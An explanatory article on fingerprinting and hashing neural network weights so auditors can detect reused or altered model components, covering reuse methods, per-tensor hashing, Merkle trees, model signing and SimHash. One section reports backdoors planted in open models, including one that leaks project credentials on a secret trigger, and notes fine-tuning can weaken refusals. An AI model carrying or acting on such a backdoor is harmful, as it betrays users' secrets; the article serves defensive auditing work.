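# Fingerprints of neural network weights for identifying reused model components

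## Reused model parts and the questions an auditor asks about them

Weight fingerprinting is a family of methods for identifying a neural network, or part of one, from its weights, also called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers from random starting values until the network does its task well. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion weights. Because training at that scale is so expensive, developers often start from weights that somebody else has trained and published. An auditor, meaning anyone who has to vouch for a model's safety, may then want to know whether part of a new product has already been tested under another name.

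Software keeps weights in tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a fixed shape. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns is a tensor, and so is a list of 4,096 numbers. A checkpoint is a saved, complete set of a model's weights. It usually comes with two smaller files that contain no weights. The configuration file records the architecture (the number, width and kinds of layers), and the tokenizer cuts text into the pieces that the model processes. A component is a part of a model that a developer can take from elsewhere, such as an image encoder or a block of layers.

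### How developers reuse weights

The simplest form of reuse is copying a model, perhaps under a new name or in a new file format. The next simplest is fine-tuning, in which a developer resumes training from a published checkpoint, called the base model, on a new and usually much smaller dataset. Any weight may change, though most change only slightly. The resulting model is called a derivative. Practitioners tend to call the same process continued pretraining when the new dataset has many billions of words.

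Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper kind of fine-tuning. The developer freezes an original matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. The developer can publish B and A on their own as an adapter, a small file that is useless without its base model, or add the product BA to W and publish the full model, which looks like any other.

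Merging combines two or more checkpoints. The simplest method takes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights, θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂. Merging usually works only when the checkpoints descend from the same base, because separate training runs arrange their neurons in unrelated orders. A merged model has more than one parent, so a family of models may not form a tree.

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. A common method takes a block of weights, picks a scale s, and replaces each weight w with the whole number q nearest to w/s. The software later computes with s × q. At 4 bits, q can take only 16 values. With s = 0.01, a weight of 0.0234 is stored as 2 and used as 0.02. Almost every number in the file changes, but the model usually behaves nearly the same. Pruning removes weights that seem to matter little. Setting individual weights to zero keeps the tensors' shapes,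 but cutting out whole neurons or layers changes them, so the old and new tensors no longer line up entry by entry.

The ways people reuse models differ between fields. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) mapped about 63,000 models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them. Merging was about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models, and quantization was routine for language models but rare for vision models. Recent image generators relied heavily on adapters.

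Developers also take a single component from one model and use it in another. For instance, they often give a language model the ability to handle pictures by attaching a ready-made image encoder, a network that turns a picture into lists of numbers, and training a small connector between the two. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports download figures that suggest parts circulate widely on their own. CLIP, an OpenAI model whose image encoder many other systems use, was among the most downloaded models of all time. A package of only text encoders for the image generator Flux was among the most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025.

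One model can mix several of these histories. Cursor, which makes a code editor, describes in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) how it built its programming model. It continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large body of text, mostly code. It then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training favours the attempts that succeed, and this stage updated every parameter. To make the model faster, Cursor also added some layers that predict several words ahead and trained them from scratch, so the answer to whether the model is Kimi depends on which tensors an auditor examines.

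Which kinds of borrowing count as descent depends partly on the definition used. The Model Provenance Constitution, a document from the networking company Cisco, bases provenance (where a set of weights came from and what was done to it) on a causal chain of derivation between weights. It includes every kind of reuse described above, as well as distillation, in which a developer trains a new "student" model to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher". A student that starts from random values need not contain any weights copied from its teacher, so comparing their weights may reveal no link even though the student learned from the teacher. A narrower definition of a derivative, as a model made by changing another model's weights, better fits what such a comparison can detect.

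### What the public record leaves out

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) that Hugging Face hosted more than 3 million public models by December 2026, and that users had added about 2 million repositories of all kinds in the first ten months of that year. Over 170,000 of the models were derivatives of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. Such counts depend on what uploaders choose to declare. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen.

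Most of these millions of models hardly matter in practice, since 85.6% of them have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) from the financial news site 华尔街见闻. But reuse is just as common among the largest models. According to the same article, which summarises a Hugging Face report, most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones.

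The obvious place to look up a model's origin is its model card, the documentation page that an uploader is supposed to supply. Horwitz and colleagues found that uploaders had named a parent for fewer than 30% of models. Estimates of how many models have a card conflict. Horwitz and colleagues say in one passage that over 60% of models lack one and in another that over 50% do, whereas Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models. The estimates may differ partly because of what each study counted as a card, since the shortest card in Laufer and colleagues' study had 11 characters.

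Where model cards exist, they get worse from parent models to their derivatives. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its derivative's. About 30% of derivatives had cards with wording typical of automatic generation. In 15% of the parent–derivative pairs with a recorded licence, the derivative had a different licence from its parent. These changes tended to be from restrictive licences to permissive ones, sometimes apparently against the terms of the original.

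Even a correctly declared parent may be a copy of another model. According to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research, the third-largest source of derivatives on the platform in mid-2026 was Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized and ready-to-tune builds of other people's models.

Some developers don't disclose a model's origin at launch. Cursor's announcement of Composer 2 in March 2026 did not mention Kimi, the Moonshot model it was built on. Accounts differ on how the link was discovered. A user on Cursor's forum, in the thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, pointed to a model name that others had spotted in a web address, while The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Kimi employees who had looked into the model. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger then called the omission "a miss". Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, said that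 only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, as eWeek reported in *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor has since disclosed the lineage in its technical report. If the users' account is right, the link was exposed by a stray label that a more careful engineer would have removed.

*Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes two older cases. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model named miqu-1-70b, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal Mistral model that a business partner's employee had leaked. Later that year the team behind Llama3-V withdrew its model after admitting that it was derived from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, another group's model, which the team had not credited.

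A shared name also doesn't mean that one model was derived from another. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B share a name and a maker, but Cisco lists such pairs as examples of models with no derivation between them, because each size had its own training run.

Configuration files are no better as evidence. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* points out that Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all build their models from the same standard parts, so two files can be identical even when the weights have nothing in common. OpenLLaMA's developers, for example, reproduced the architecture of Meta's Llama but trained their model from scratch. Tokenizers have the same weakness, since StableLM and Pythia use an identical one but share no weights. A developer can also edit any of these files in a minute without affecting how the model runs, though some edits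 need a small matching change to the code. Disguising the weights without damaging the model is much harder, so tools such as Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compare the weights themselves.

### Same bits, same origin, same behaviour

"Is this the model we already tested?" bundles together three questions, and an auditor needs to keep them apart.

1. Are these the same bits? This is a question about files or stored numbers, with a yes or no answer. An auditor can settle it with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes completely if any bit of the file changes.
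2. Do they have the same origin? Here the auditor asks about history: whether one set of weights descends from the other, or both from a common ancestor. The evidence comes in degrees, and fingerprints are the main tool.
3. Do they behave as the tested model did? This concerns what the model does when it runs, and above all whether its safety-tested status carries over. That status is a record that one exact set of weights passed stated tests under stated conditions.

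Suppose a company sells insurers an assistant that examines photographs of damaged cars and drafts claim reports. The company downloaded a well-known image encoder and left it unchanged, fine-tuned an open language model on its own archive of old claims, and trained the connector between the two from scratch. The auditor has test records for the original encoder and language model.

The encoder matches the one in the test record bit for bit. This also settles its origin, since two separate training runs would never arrive at the same hundreds of millions of numbers by chance. Given the same picture and the same software, it will produce the same output as the recorded encoder. Nearly every tensor in the language model differs from the original, so the two are not identical, but a good fingerprint would still show where the model came from. Its behaviour may have changed. For example, the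 original may have refused to help invent evidence for a false claim, and training on old claims may have unintentionally weakened that refusal. An auditor who knows the parent model can decide which old test results to look up and which tests to repeat first. The connector matches no recorded component, as expected, and nobody has yet tested the three parts together.

If the company's engineers quantize the encoder to 8 bits to fit it onto a phone, its weights are no longer identical to the original's, but it does practically what it did before. If a rival trains its own language model from random values on similar data and gets the same scores on every test in the auditor's file, the two models behave alike, as far as those tests can measure, without any common origin. Identical weights are strong evidence on all three questions, at least for a component on its own. Different weights leave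 the questions of common origin and common behaviour open, and common origin does not establish common behaviour.

### Access to the weights, and marks put in on purpose

Hashes and parameter fingerprints require access to the weights, but an outsider can often only send a model prompts and study the replies. In March 2026 an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Observers suspected that it was an unreleased model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, because its advertised size and memory fitted the rumours and it gave the same knowledge cut-off date as DeepSeek's own chatbot. It turned out to be a test version of a model from the phone maker Xiaomi (Telegraph India, *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*). Researchers have more systematic ways of identifying a model from its outputs, such as asking it a fixed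 set of questions and comparing the pattern of answers. Methods that use the weights are open to anybody if the model can be downloaded. The developer of a closed model such as Composer 2 has to give the auditor access to the weights, or compute the fingerprint and give the auditor some reason to trust it.

A parameter fingerprint is a summary computed from a model's existing weights that should stay stable in derivatives and differ between independently trained models. A watermark is a mark that the developer deliberately adds, either as a pattern in the weights or as a hidden trigger, a secret input to which only the marked model gives a certain reply. (Text watermarks, which mark a model's output, are used to trace the text rather than the model.) Xu and colleagues call both methods "fingerprinting", "intrinsic" for the first and "invasive" for the second, though they note that the word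 originally covered only the first. The narrower sense suits an auditor better because the two methods require different preparations. A watermark helps only if the original developer added it before release and will share the means of checking it. A fingerprint requires no preparation by the developer, so an auditor can compute one today for a checkpoint published years ago. Its weakness is that nobody designed it to be unique, so researchers have to test whether unrelated models get different fingerprints and whether derivatives keep theirs.

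## Checking whether two sets of weights are exactly the same

To check whether a new file of weights is the same as one tested earlier, an auditor can start by comparing their cryptographic hashes. The usual choice is SHA-256, a public function that turns a file of practically any length into 256 bits, normally written as 64 characters. If the test record includes the tested file's hash, the auditor only has to hash the new file and compare the two strings, and doesn't need a copy of the original.

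There are far more possible files than hashes, so different files with the same SHA-256 hash must exist, but nobody can feasibly find them. Second-preimage resistance means that, given a particular file, nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same hash. Collision resistance is stronger and means that nobody can feasibly find any two different files with the same hash, even when free to choose both. Second-preimage resistance is enough if an honest developer submitted the tested model and somebody else later tries to pass off another model as that one. But a dishonest supplier could try to prepare two models with the same hash, submit the harmless one for testing and ship the other, and preventing this requires collision resistance.

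A brute-force search for a SHA-256 collision takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Researchers have produced collisions for the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, so if a test record contains only an MD5 hash, a supplier could prepare two sets of weights with the same hash, submit one for testing and deliver the other. Accidental collisions are not a practical concern. Among a trillion different tensors, the chance that any two share a SHA-256 hash is below 1 in 10⁵³.

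### From whole files to single tensors

Hashing the whole file identifies exact copies, even if they have been renamed. It fails if anything else in the file changes, even a text label. The insurance company from the earlier example might save its unchanged image encoder in the same file as its fine-tuned language model. The encoder's weights would be identical to those in the test record, but the file's hash would not match any hash on record.

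Hashing each tensor separately solves this problem. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports that two file formats, safetensors and GGUF, accounted for over 90% of the storage on Hugging Face in 2025. Files in both formats begin with a header that lists every tensor's name, shape, number format and position, so a program can find and hash each one. In the paper's tests, hashing tensors separately ran at 1,350 megabytes per second on a 48-core server. At that speed, a model with 8 billion two-byte weights takes about 12 seconds.

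Tensor hashes can also reveal a parent model that the uploader never declared. If a developer trains a LoRA adapter for only the attention matrices and then merges it into the base model, every other tensor stays exactly the same, so its hash still matches the base model's. Lineage information is often missing even for popular models. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth of Hugging Face repositories had none in March 2026.

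A registry (a database of known checkpoints) needs little space for exact hashes. Lan and colleagues' collection of 2,890 models contained 741,689 different tensors, whose SHA-256 hashes would fit in 24 megabytes. Their system uses xxHash128, which is faster but not cryptographic. xxHash128 is reasonable when the goal is to save disk space, but an auditor who must consider deliberate forgery should use SHA-256.

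Matching tensors are weak evidence of reuse if they contain only zeros or only ones. Many networks start some tensors at exactly these values, and if training never changes them, unrelated models will have identical copies. An auditor should ignore constant tensors and rely mostly on matches between large trained ones. The hash should cover each tensor's shape and number format as well as its raw bytes, because the same 16 numbers can fill a 2 × 8 matrix or a 4 × 4 one.

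A Merkle tree combines many tensor hashes into one. Suppose a model has 300 tensors. The software hashes each of them, which gives 300 "leaves". It then joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

parent = H(left child ‖ right child)

Here H is SHA-256 and ‖ means writing one hash after the other. A hash without a partner moves up to the next level unchanged. The 300 leaves give 150 hashes, then 75, 38, 19, 10, 5, 3, 2 and 1. The last hash, called the root, stands for the whole set.

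If a developer changes tensor 137, its leaf changes, and so do the root and the eight hashes on the path between them. The other 299 leaves stay the same. Somebody with both the old and new trees can find the altered tensor in nine steps by starting at the root and following whichever child differs.

The tree also lets a supplier prove that one tensor belongs to a tested set without showing the rest. For tensor 137, the supplier gives the auditor the tensor and nine hashes (288 bytes in total), one for each neighbouring node along the path to the root. The auditor hashes the tensor, combines the result with the nine hashes in order, and checks whether the final hash matches the root in the test record. To pass this check with a different tensor, the supplier would have to break SHA-256.

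For 300 tensors, a plain list of hashes would take only 9,600 bytes and is simpler to handle than a hash tree. The tree is worthwhile when the supplier wants to keep the rest of the model private, or when there are millions of pieces, since proving that one piece belongs to a set of 222 million takes only about 28 hashes. A root that a developer publishes in advance is also a simple commitment, a value that binds the developer to one exact set of weights. FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and collaborators, uses a more elaborate commitment to prove which model wrote a given reply (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026).

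### What a signature adds

A hash is only as trustworthy as its source. If a website offers both a model and its hash, an intruder who replaces the model can replace the hash too. A digital signature addresses this problem. The publisher computes the signature from the hash using a private key, and anybody with the matching public key can check it. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a different model.

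The main standard for this is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The signing tool writes a manifest that lists every file in the model with its hash, and the publisher signs the whole manifest. The list can include the configuration, the tokenizer and datasets. The signature sits in a separate file, so the publisher doesn't have to alter or repackage the model. Because the manifest has one hash per file, not one per tensor, a component copied from a signed model into a new file will no longer match the manifest.

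Publishers can sign a model with a company certificate, a certificate they issued to themselves, a bare key or Sigstore. Sigstore is an open-source service that ties a signature to an online identity, such as an e-mail account, and records it in a public log, so publishers do not have to guard a key for years. The sample commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the person checking a model to state whose signature they expect. This matters because anyone can sign any model, so a valid signature shows who vouched for the files but not necessarily who trained the model. For example, someone who uploads a leaked model can sign it under their own name, and the check will succeed for that name.

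A signature does not show that a model is safe. A publisher can sign a dangerous model without knowing it, and anyone who steals a signing key can make signatures that look just like the owner's. NVIDIA signs the models it distributes and lists signing separately from its audit of each model's code and weights.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full release of tools for signing models in April 2025. NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF also reports a prototype with Google's model-sharing site Kaggle that signs models automatically on upload. But the package page for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, released in October 2025, still carried the label "Alpha", and in April 2026 Help Net Security wrote that many repositories offered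 limited cryptographic assurance of where a model came from or how it had been modified.

The OpenSSF format has a section for notes about a model, but in mid-2025 its developers were still deciding what it should include, such as training data sources and the model's version. Google (2025) also described plans to sign datasets and eventually to build tamper-proof records that both people and machines can read.

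For now, developers who want to record such details usually put them in a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the parts in a piece of software. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can also list AI models and the models they derive from. A bill of materials can give the hash of each part, which an auditor can check. But Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, points out that both formats record a model's lineage without any cryptographic verification. Sharif proposes a chain of signed statements from the training data to the model's output, each referring to the one before. The chain would show who made each claim and whether anyone had altered it since, but the signer could still have lied.

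### Why Microsoft and NVIDIA put provenance first

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Scovetta (2026) announced it on Microsoft's security blog in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior", as quoted in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Under this guidance, a company should first use a cryptographic signature to confirm that it received the file the developer published, and only then test how the model behaves. If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk.

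The reason given for checking the weights themselves is that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves". Somebody may have fine-tuned, merged or compressed an open model before a company receives it. These changes can weaken the model's built-in protections without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks, so a tester who checks only that the model works may not notice them.

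Comparing a model's hash with the original's would immediately expose two backdoor attacks that Help Net Security describes. In one, the security firm ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model ran inside a programming tool and encountered a secret trigger, it leaked the project's credentials. A tester who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it. In the other, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

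Checking that the weights match would not help if the original developer had put in a backdoor. The guidance uses "provenance" to mean only whether the file is the one that a known publisher released, not the model's full history. A company that has confirmed this still has to test the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reports that on December 1, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for this testing that it developed with Microsoft and others.

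### Changes that break an exact match

Many common operations change a model's hash while changing the model slightly or not at all. An auditor can remove the effect of some of these operations by converting both models to a canonical form before hashing them. This form uses one naming scheme, one tensor order and one number format, and leaves out labels and other text, so the same weights always produce the same bytes.

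Converting weights to a canonical form before hashing helps when two copies use different number formats. FP32 stores each number in 32 bits, and BF16, the usual format for large language models, keeps only the first 16. Converting BF16 to FP32 adds 16 zero bits to the end of each number, which changes every tensor's hash without changing any values. If the canonical form expands everything to FP32, the hashes match again.

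| Change | Does the file hash match? | Does the tensor hash match? | What restores the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tensors split into different files | No | Yes | Comparing tensors instead of files |
| Tensors renamed or put in another order | No | Yes, if the hash leaves out the name | Standard names and order |
| BF16 numbers saved as FP32 | No | No | Expanding both models to FP32 |
| FP32 numbers rounded to BF16 | No | Rarely | Rounding the original in the same way |
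| Quantization to 4 bits | No | No, for quantized tensors | Repeating the same quantization on the original |
| New words added to the vocabulary | No | No for the embedding table | Hashing the table row by row |
| One step of fine-tuning | No | Rarely, for tensors in training | Nothing |

Rounding and quantization discard information, so no canonical form can recover the original numbers. An auditor who has the original weights can instead apply the same operation to them and compare the results. This works if the auditor knows the exact procedure and it always gives the same result. Some quantization methods choose their settings by running sample text through the model, and small differences in software or hardware could then change a few of the stored values. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar approach for storage, in which a platform could keep one full model and generate its quantized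 versions when users request them.

The embedding table holds one row of numbers for each piece of text the model can read, and developers often add a few new pieces when they fine-tune. Adding rows changes the hash of the whole tensor, even if the old rows stay exactly the same. Hashing each row separately would still match the old rows, but it would take tens of thousands of hashes for a single tensor.

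A canonical form can also hide differences that matter. Swapping two matrices of the same shape would break the model but leave the set of tensor hashes unchanged, so the auditor needs to check each tensor's position as well as its contents. Everyone who uses a registry also has to follow the same version of the rules for producing the canonical form, or identical models will get different hashes.

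An exact hash cannot link a fine-tuned tensor to its original if even one weight has changed, because the new hash looks as different as that of an unrelated model. Rounding may leave many weights unchanged after one small training step. Near 0.0234, for example, BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding will usually erase a change of 0.00001. But BF16 is more precise for smaller numbers, and a matrix with 16.8 million weights has plenty of small ones that such a step can change. Measuring closeness requires another kind of code, such as a locality-sensitive hash.

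A developer who wants to hide where a model came from can easily avoid an exact match by slightly changing one weight in every tensor, which has no noticeable effect on what the model does. A mismatch is therefore no evidence that a model is original.

### How much reuse is bit-exact

The best figures on exact reuse come from research on storage. Platforms such as Hugging Face save space through deduplication, which keeps one copy of identical data and replaces the others with pointers. Wang and colleagues compared hashes of 5.69 million model files on Hugging Face in a study whose final version is *ZipLLM* (2026). About 1.18 million files (21%) were exact duplicates, but they were smaller than average and made up only 8.2% of the data. A third of all repositories contained at least one duplicate, often because a user had re-uploaded someone else's model unchanged.

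The team randomly sampled 1,742 repositories, 20 terabytes in all, from five families of language models and removed duplicates of different sizes. "Chunks" here are stretches of a file, averaging 85 kilobytes, that the software picks out without regard to where tensors begin and end.

| What the software compared | Data saved | Different hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 3.8% | 5,683 |
| Layers | 7.5% | 63,878 |
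| Tensors | 11.1% | 452,109 |
| Chunks | 12.1% | 221,818,920 |

Hashing individual tensors instead of whole files nearly triples the exact reuse an auditor can detect. Hashing chunks of tensors adds only one percentage point and requires almost 500 times as many hashes. In one model examined in detail, the only major difference between tensor and chunk hashing was in the embedding table, probably because of added vocabulary.

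Lan and colleagues got a similar result from 2,890 models. Removing duplicate tensors cut their number by 23%, from 961,509 to 741,689, but their total size by only 11%, from 44.86 to 40.11 terabytes. This is weaker confirmation than an independent study would give, because the two teams overlap and the later study rebuilt its sample from the earlier one.

Much more of the data is similar but not identical. When Wang and colleagues also stored fine-tuned models as differences from their base, the total saving rose to 49.5%. Lan and colleagues chose the best reference separately for each tensor and saved 70.5% of what remained after deduplication. ZipNN, which compresses each model on its own, saved about a third of the data in both studies, so only the saving beyond that suggests similarity between models. These results are broadly consistent with *NeurStore* (2025), another storage study,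 which notes that exact duplicates are rare inside deep learning models and uses the similarity between models to save space.

Quantized models can be an exception. Wang and colleagues tested one public repository of quantized versions of Google's Gemma 2, which shrank from 191 to 93 gigabytes when they removed duplicate tensors. This is probably because different quantization recipes treat some tensors in the same way. An auditor with a record of one quantized version may therefore find exact matches in another, even if neither matches the full-precision original.

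These percentages describe stored data from popular families of language models, and they probably understate how often products use unchanged weights. Of the 1,742 repositories in Wang and colleagues' sample, 388 were small adapter repositories, which together took up 0.09% of the space. An adapter's base model may be bit-for-bit identical to the one in an auditor's records, but the adapter's repository doesn't contain a second copy of it, so this reuse isn't included in the count of duplicates.

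## Hashing weights so that similar weights get similar codes

Unlike SHA-256, a locality-sensitive hash (LSH) is likely to give similar inputs similar or equal codes. According to *SimKey* (2025), a paper on watermarking text, computer scientists first developed these hashes in the late 1990s to find near neighbours quickly in large collections. An auditor could use them to search a registry of known models for tensors similar to one from an unfamiliar model.

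Locality sensitivity is a property of a whole family of hash functions, from which the software picks one at random. Qu, Ateniese and colleagues (2026), in *TENNOR*, give the usual definition. Take a distance d, a radius r and a factor c greater than 1. A family is (r, cr, p₁, p₂)-sensitive if, for any two items x and y and a randomly chosen function h:

- when d(x, y) ≤ r, the chance that h(x) = h(y) is at least p₁;
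- when d(x, y) > cr, the chance that h(x) = h(y) is at most p₂.

The family is useful only if p₁ is larger than p₂. The definition does not cover pairs whose distance is between r and cr. The probabilities come from the random choice of h, not from the data, so the guarantee holds for any pair of items, including weights with a lot of regular structure.

*Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms* (Charikar, 2002) uses a different definition, in which the chance that h(x) = h(y) equals the similarity of x and y on a scale from 0 to 1. Software can then estimate the similarity of two items by applying many functions from the family to both and counting how often the results agree.

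### SimHash

SimHash, which comes from Charikar's paper, is the locality-sensitive hash for angles. The software writes all the entries of a tensor in a fixed order, as one long vector x. It then draws a random vector v of the same length, with each entry taken from a normal distribution with mean 0, and records one bit:

h(x) = 1 if v · x > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here v · x is the dot product, the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The vector v defines a plane through the origin, and the bit indicates which side of the plane x is on.

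Suppose that x and y are two vectors with an angle θ between them. Both lie in a flat, two-dimensional sheet, and the random plane cuts this sheet along a line through the origin. The two vectors get different bits exactly when the line passes between them. The normal distribution favours no direction, so every orientation of the line is equally likely. The orientations cover half a turn, or π radians, and those that separate x from y cover an angle θ. Therefore:

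P(the bits differ) = θ/π

If the distance in the definition above is the angle, SimHash has p₁ = 1 − r/π and p₂ = 1 − cr/π. With r = 20° and cr = 60°, these are 0.89 and 0.67. One bit separates near pairs from far ones poorly, so practical codes use many random planes. The number of bits in which two codes differ, called the Hamming distance, then provides an estimate of the angle. Everyone who uses a registry needs the same planes, which they can generate from a shared seed.

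Two unrelated vectors with many entries and a mean of zero are almost perpendicular. For two unrelated matrices with 16.8 million weights each, the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 for perpendicular vectors) is typically around 0.0002. Each bit of their codes then differs with probability one half, so two 256-bit codes differ in 128 bits on average, with a standard deviation of √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8.

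| Cosine similarity | Angle | Average differing bits out of 256 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 12 | 3.3 |
| 0.95 | 18.2° | 26 | 4.8 |
| 0.70 | 45.6° | 65 | 7.0 |
| 0.50 | 60.0° | 85 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 90.0° | 128 | 8.0 |

The mean has to be zero for this to work. Some tensors hold scaling factors that start at 1 and stay close to it during training. If two unrelated tensors of this kind each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, their cosine similarity is about 0.99, and their codes differ in only about 12 bits. Subtracting each tensor's mean before hashing brings the expected difference back to 128 bits.

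At the other extreme, a small enough edit usually leaves every bit unchanged, so equal codes do not prove that the weights are identical.

### Code length, banding and search

An auditor has to choose how many differing bits still count as a match. Raising this limit misses fewer derivatives but produces more false matches, while a longer code can reduce both errors. If the limit is a quarter of the code, then with 64 bits about one in 25,000 unrelated pairs matches, and about 15% of derivatives whose cosine similarity to their parent is 0.8 are missed. With 256 bits, fewer than one in 10¹⁵ unrelated pairs match, and about 3% of those derivatives are missed.

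Comparing a new code with every entry in a registry can be slow. Leskovec (2025), in a Stanford course on large datasets, describes the usual solution for documents: hash similar ones into the same bucket, and then compare only those that share a bucket. Banding is a way to do this with long codes. The software cuts each code into b bands of m bits and keeps one table for each band. Two entries become candidates for a full comparison if all m bits agree in at least one band. If s is the chance that a single bit agrees, the chance of becoming candidates is:

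1 − (1 − sᵐ)ᵇ

The term sᵐ is the chance that one whole band agrees, and (1 − sᵐ)ᵇ is the chance that no band does. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) derives this formula for MinHash, a locality-sensitive hash for sets. It also applies to SimHash, with s = 1 − θ/π. The table shows two ways to divide a 256-bit code.

| Cosine similarity | Candidates with 16 bands of 16 bits | Candidates with 32 bands of 8 bits |
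|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 0.70 | 14% | 96% |
| 0.50 | 2.4% | 72% |
| 0 | 0.02% | 12% |

In a registry of 3 million unrelated entries, 16-bit bands produce about 700 candidates by chance, few enough to check easily, but they miss most relatives with a cosine similarity of 0.70. Bands of 8 bits find nearly all of those relatives but also produce about 350,000 chance candidates. A 4,096-bit code takes more memory but helps with both problems. Split into 256 bands of 16 bits, it would find 91% of the relatives at 0.70 and select only 0.4% of unrelated entries.

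These tables can take up a lot of memory. Rabbani, Bornstein and Huang (2023) note in *Large-Scale Distributed Learning via Private On-Device Locality-Sensitive Hashing* that SLIDE, which hashes a network's weights to speed up training, needs upwards of 50 tables. Qu and colleagues matched the retrieval quality of 50 tables with one by also searching neighbouring buckets, though they used a different locality-sensitive hash, based on which entries of a vector are largest.

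Banding is hardly necessary for a registry with one code per model. Three million 256-bit codes take up 96 megabytes, and an ordinary computer can compare a new code with all of them in a fraction of a second. Banding is more useful for a registry with one code per tensor, which would hold around a billion codes if models averaged about 330 tensors, as they do in Lan and colleagues' collection.

### Choosing what to hash

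The simplest choice is to hash the raw tensor. This should work well for ordinary fine-tuning, judging by figures from Wang and colleagues. In the language models they examined, the base weights had standard deviations between 0.015 and 0.05, and the changes made by fine-tuning had standard deviations of up to 0.02. If the changes are unrelated to the original weights, the cosine similarity of the old and new tensors is:

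1/√(1 + (σ_change/σ_weights)²)

A change one tenth the size of the weights gives a cosine similarity of 0.995, or about 8 differing bits out of 256. Even the largest change combined with the smallest weights gives 0.6, or about 76 differing bits, which is still more than six standard deviations below the 128 expected for unrelated tensors.

Wang and colleagues themselves used a more direct measure, the average number of stored bits that differ per weight. They computed it for pairs among 311 language models from four families, and the models clustered by family. Within a family, most differences were in the least significant bits, and the sign almost never changed. Using a limit of 4 differing bits per weight, they classified pairs as same-family or not with 93.5% accuracy. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 differ by about 4 bits per weight, which puts them right at the limit. This method requires reading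 both models in full and works only when their tensors have the same shapes.

Lan and colleagues compared a short summary of each tensor, called TensorSketch, instead of the full tensors. For every 1 bit in the tensor, the software adds or subtracts 1 from a pseudorandomly chosen counter in each of two rows of 1,024. Comparing the counters of two tensors gives an estimate of how many of their bits differ. The summary takes up 8 kilobytes, while searching with the tensors themselves uses about 35 megabytes of data per search.

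In tests on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, TensorSketch almost always found the tensor with the fewest differing bits. A general-purpose LSH and a search index built on the raw tensors each found it only 60–77% of the time, and a random projection to 2,048 numbers found it 32–41% of the time. TensorSketch also handled over 25,000 searches per second, compared with 31–45 for the index of raw tensors. LSH's lower accuracy matters less for auditing than for compression. Lan and colleagues needed the single best reference for compression, whereas an auditor who finds a close sibling of the right tensor has still found the right family. Lan and colleagues also did not check whether the nearest tensor was actually the parent.

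Running SimHash with 256 random planes on a raw matrix of 16.8 million weights requires 4.3 billion random numbers. Rabbani and colleagues devised a version for devices with little memory, which cuts the flattened weights into equal pieces, adds the pieces together and hashes the sum. With pieces of 4,096 entries, the planes need only about a million random numbers. But the similarity between two codes then reflects the angle between the sums, which can differ from the angle between the original vectors.

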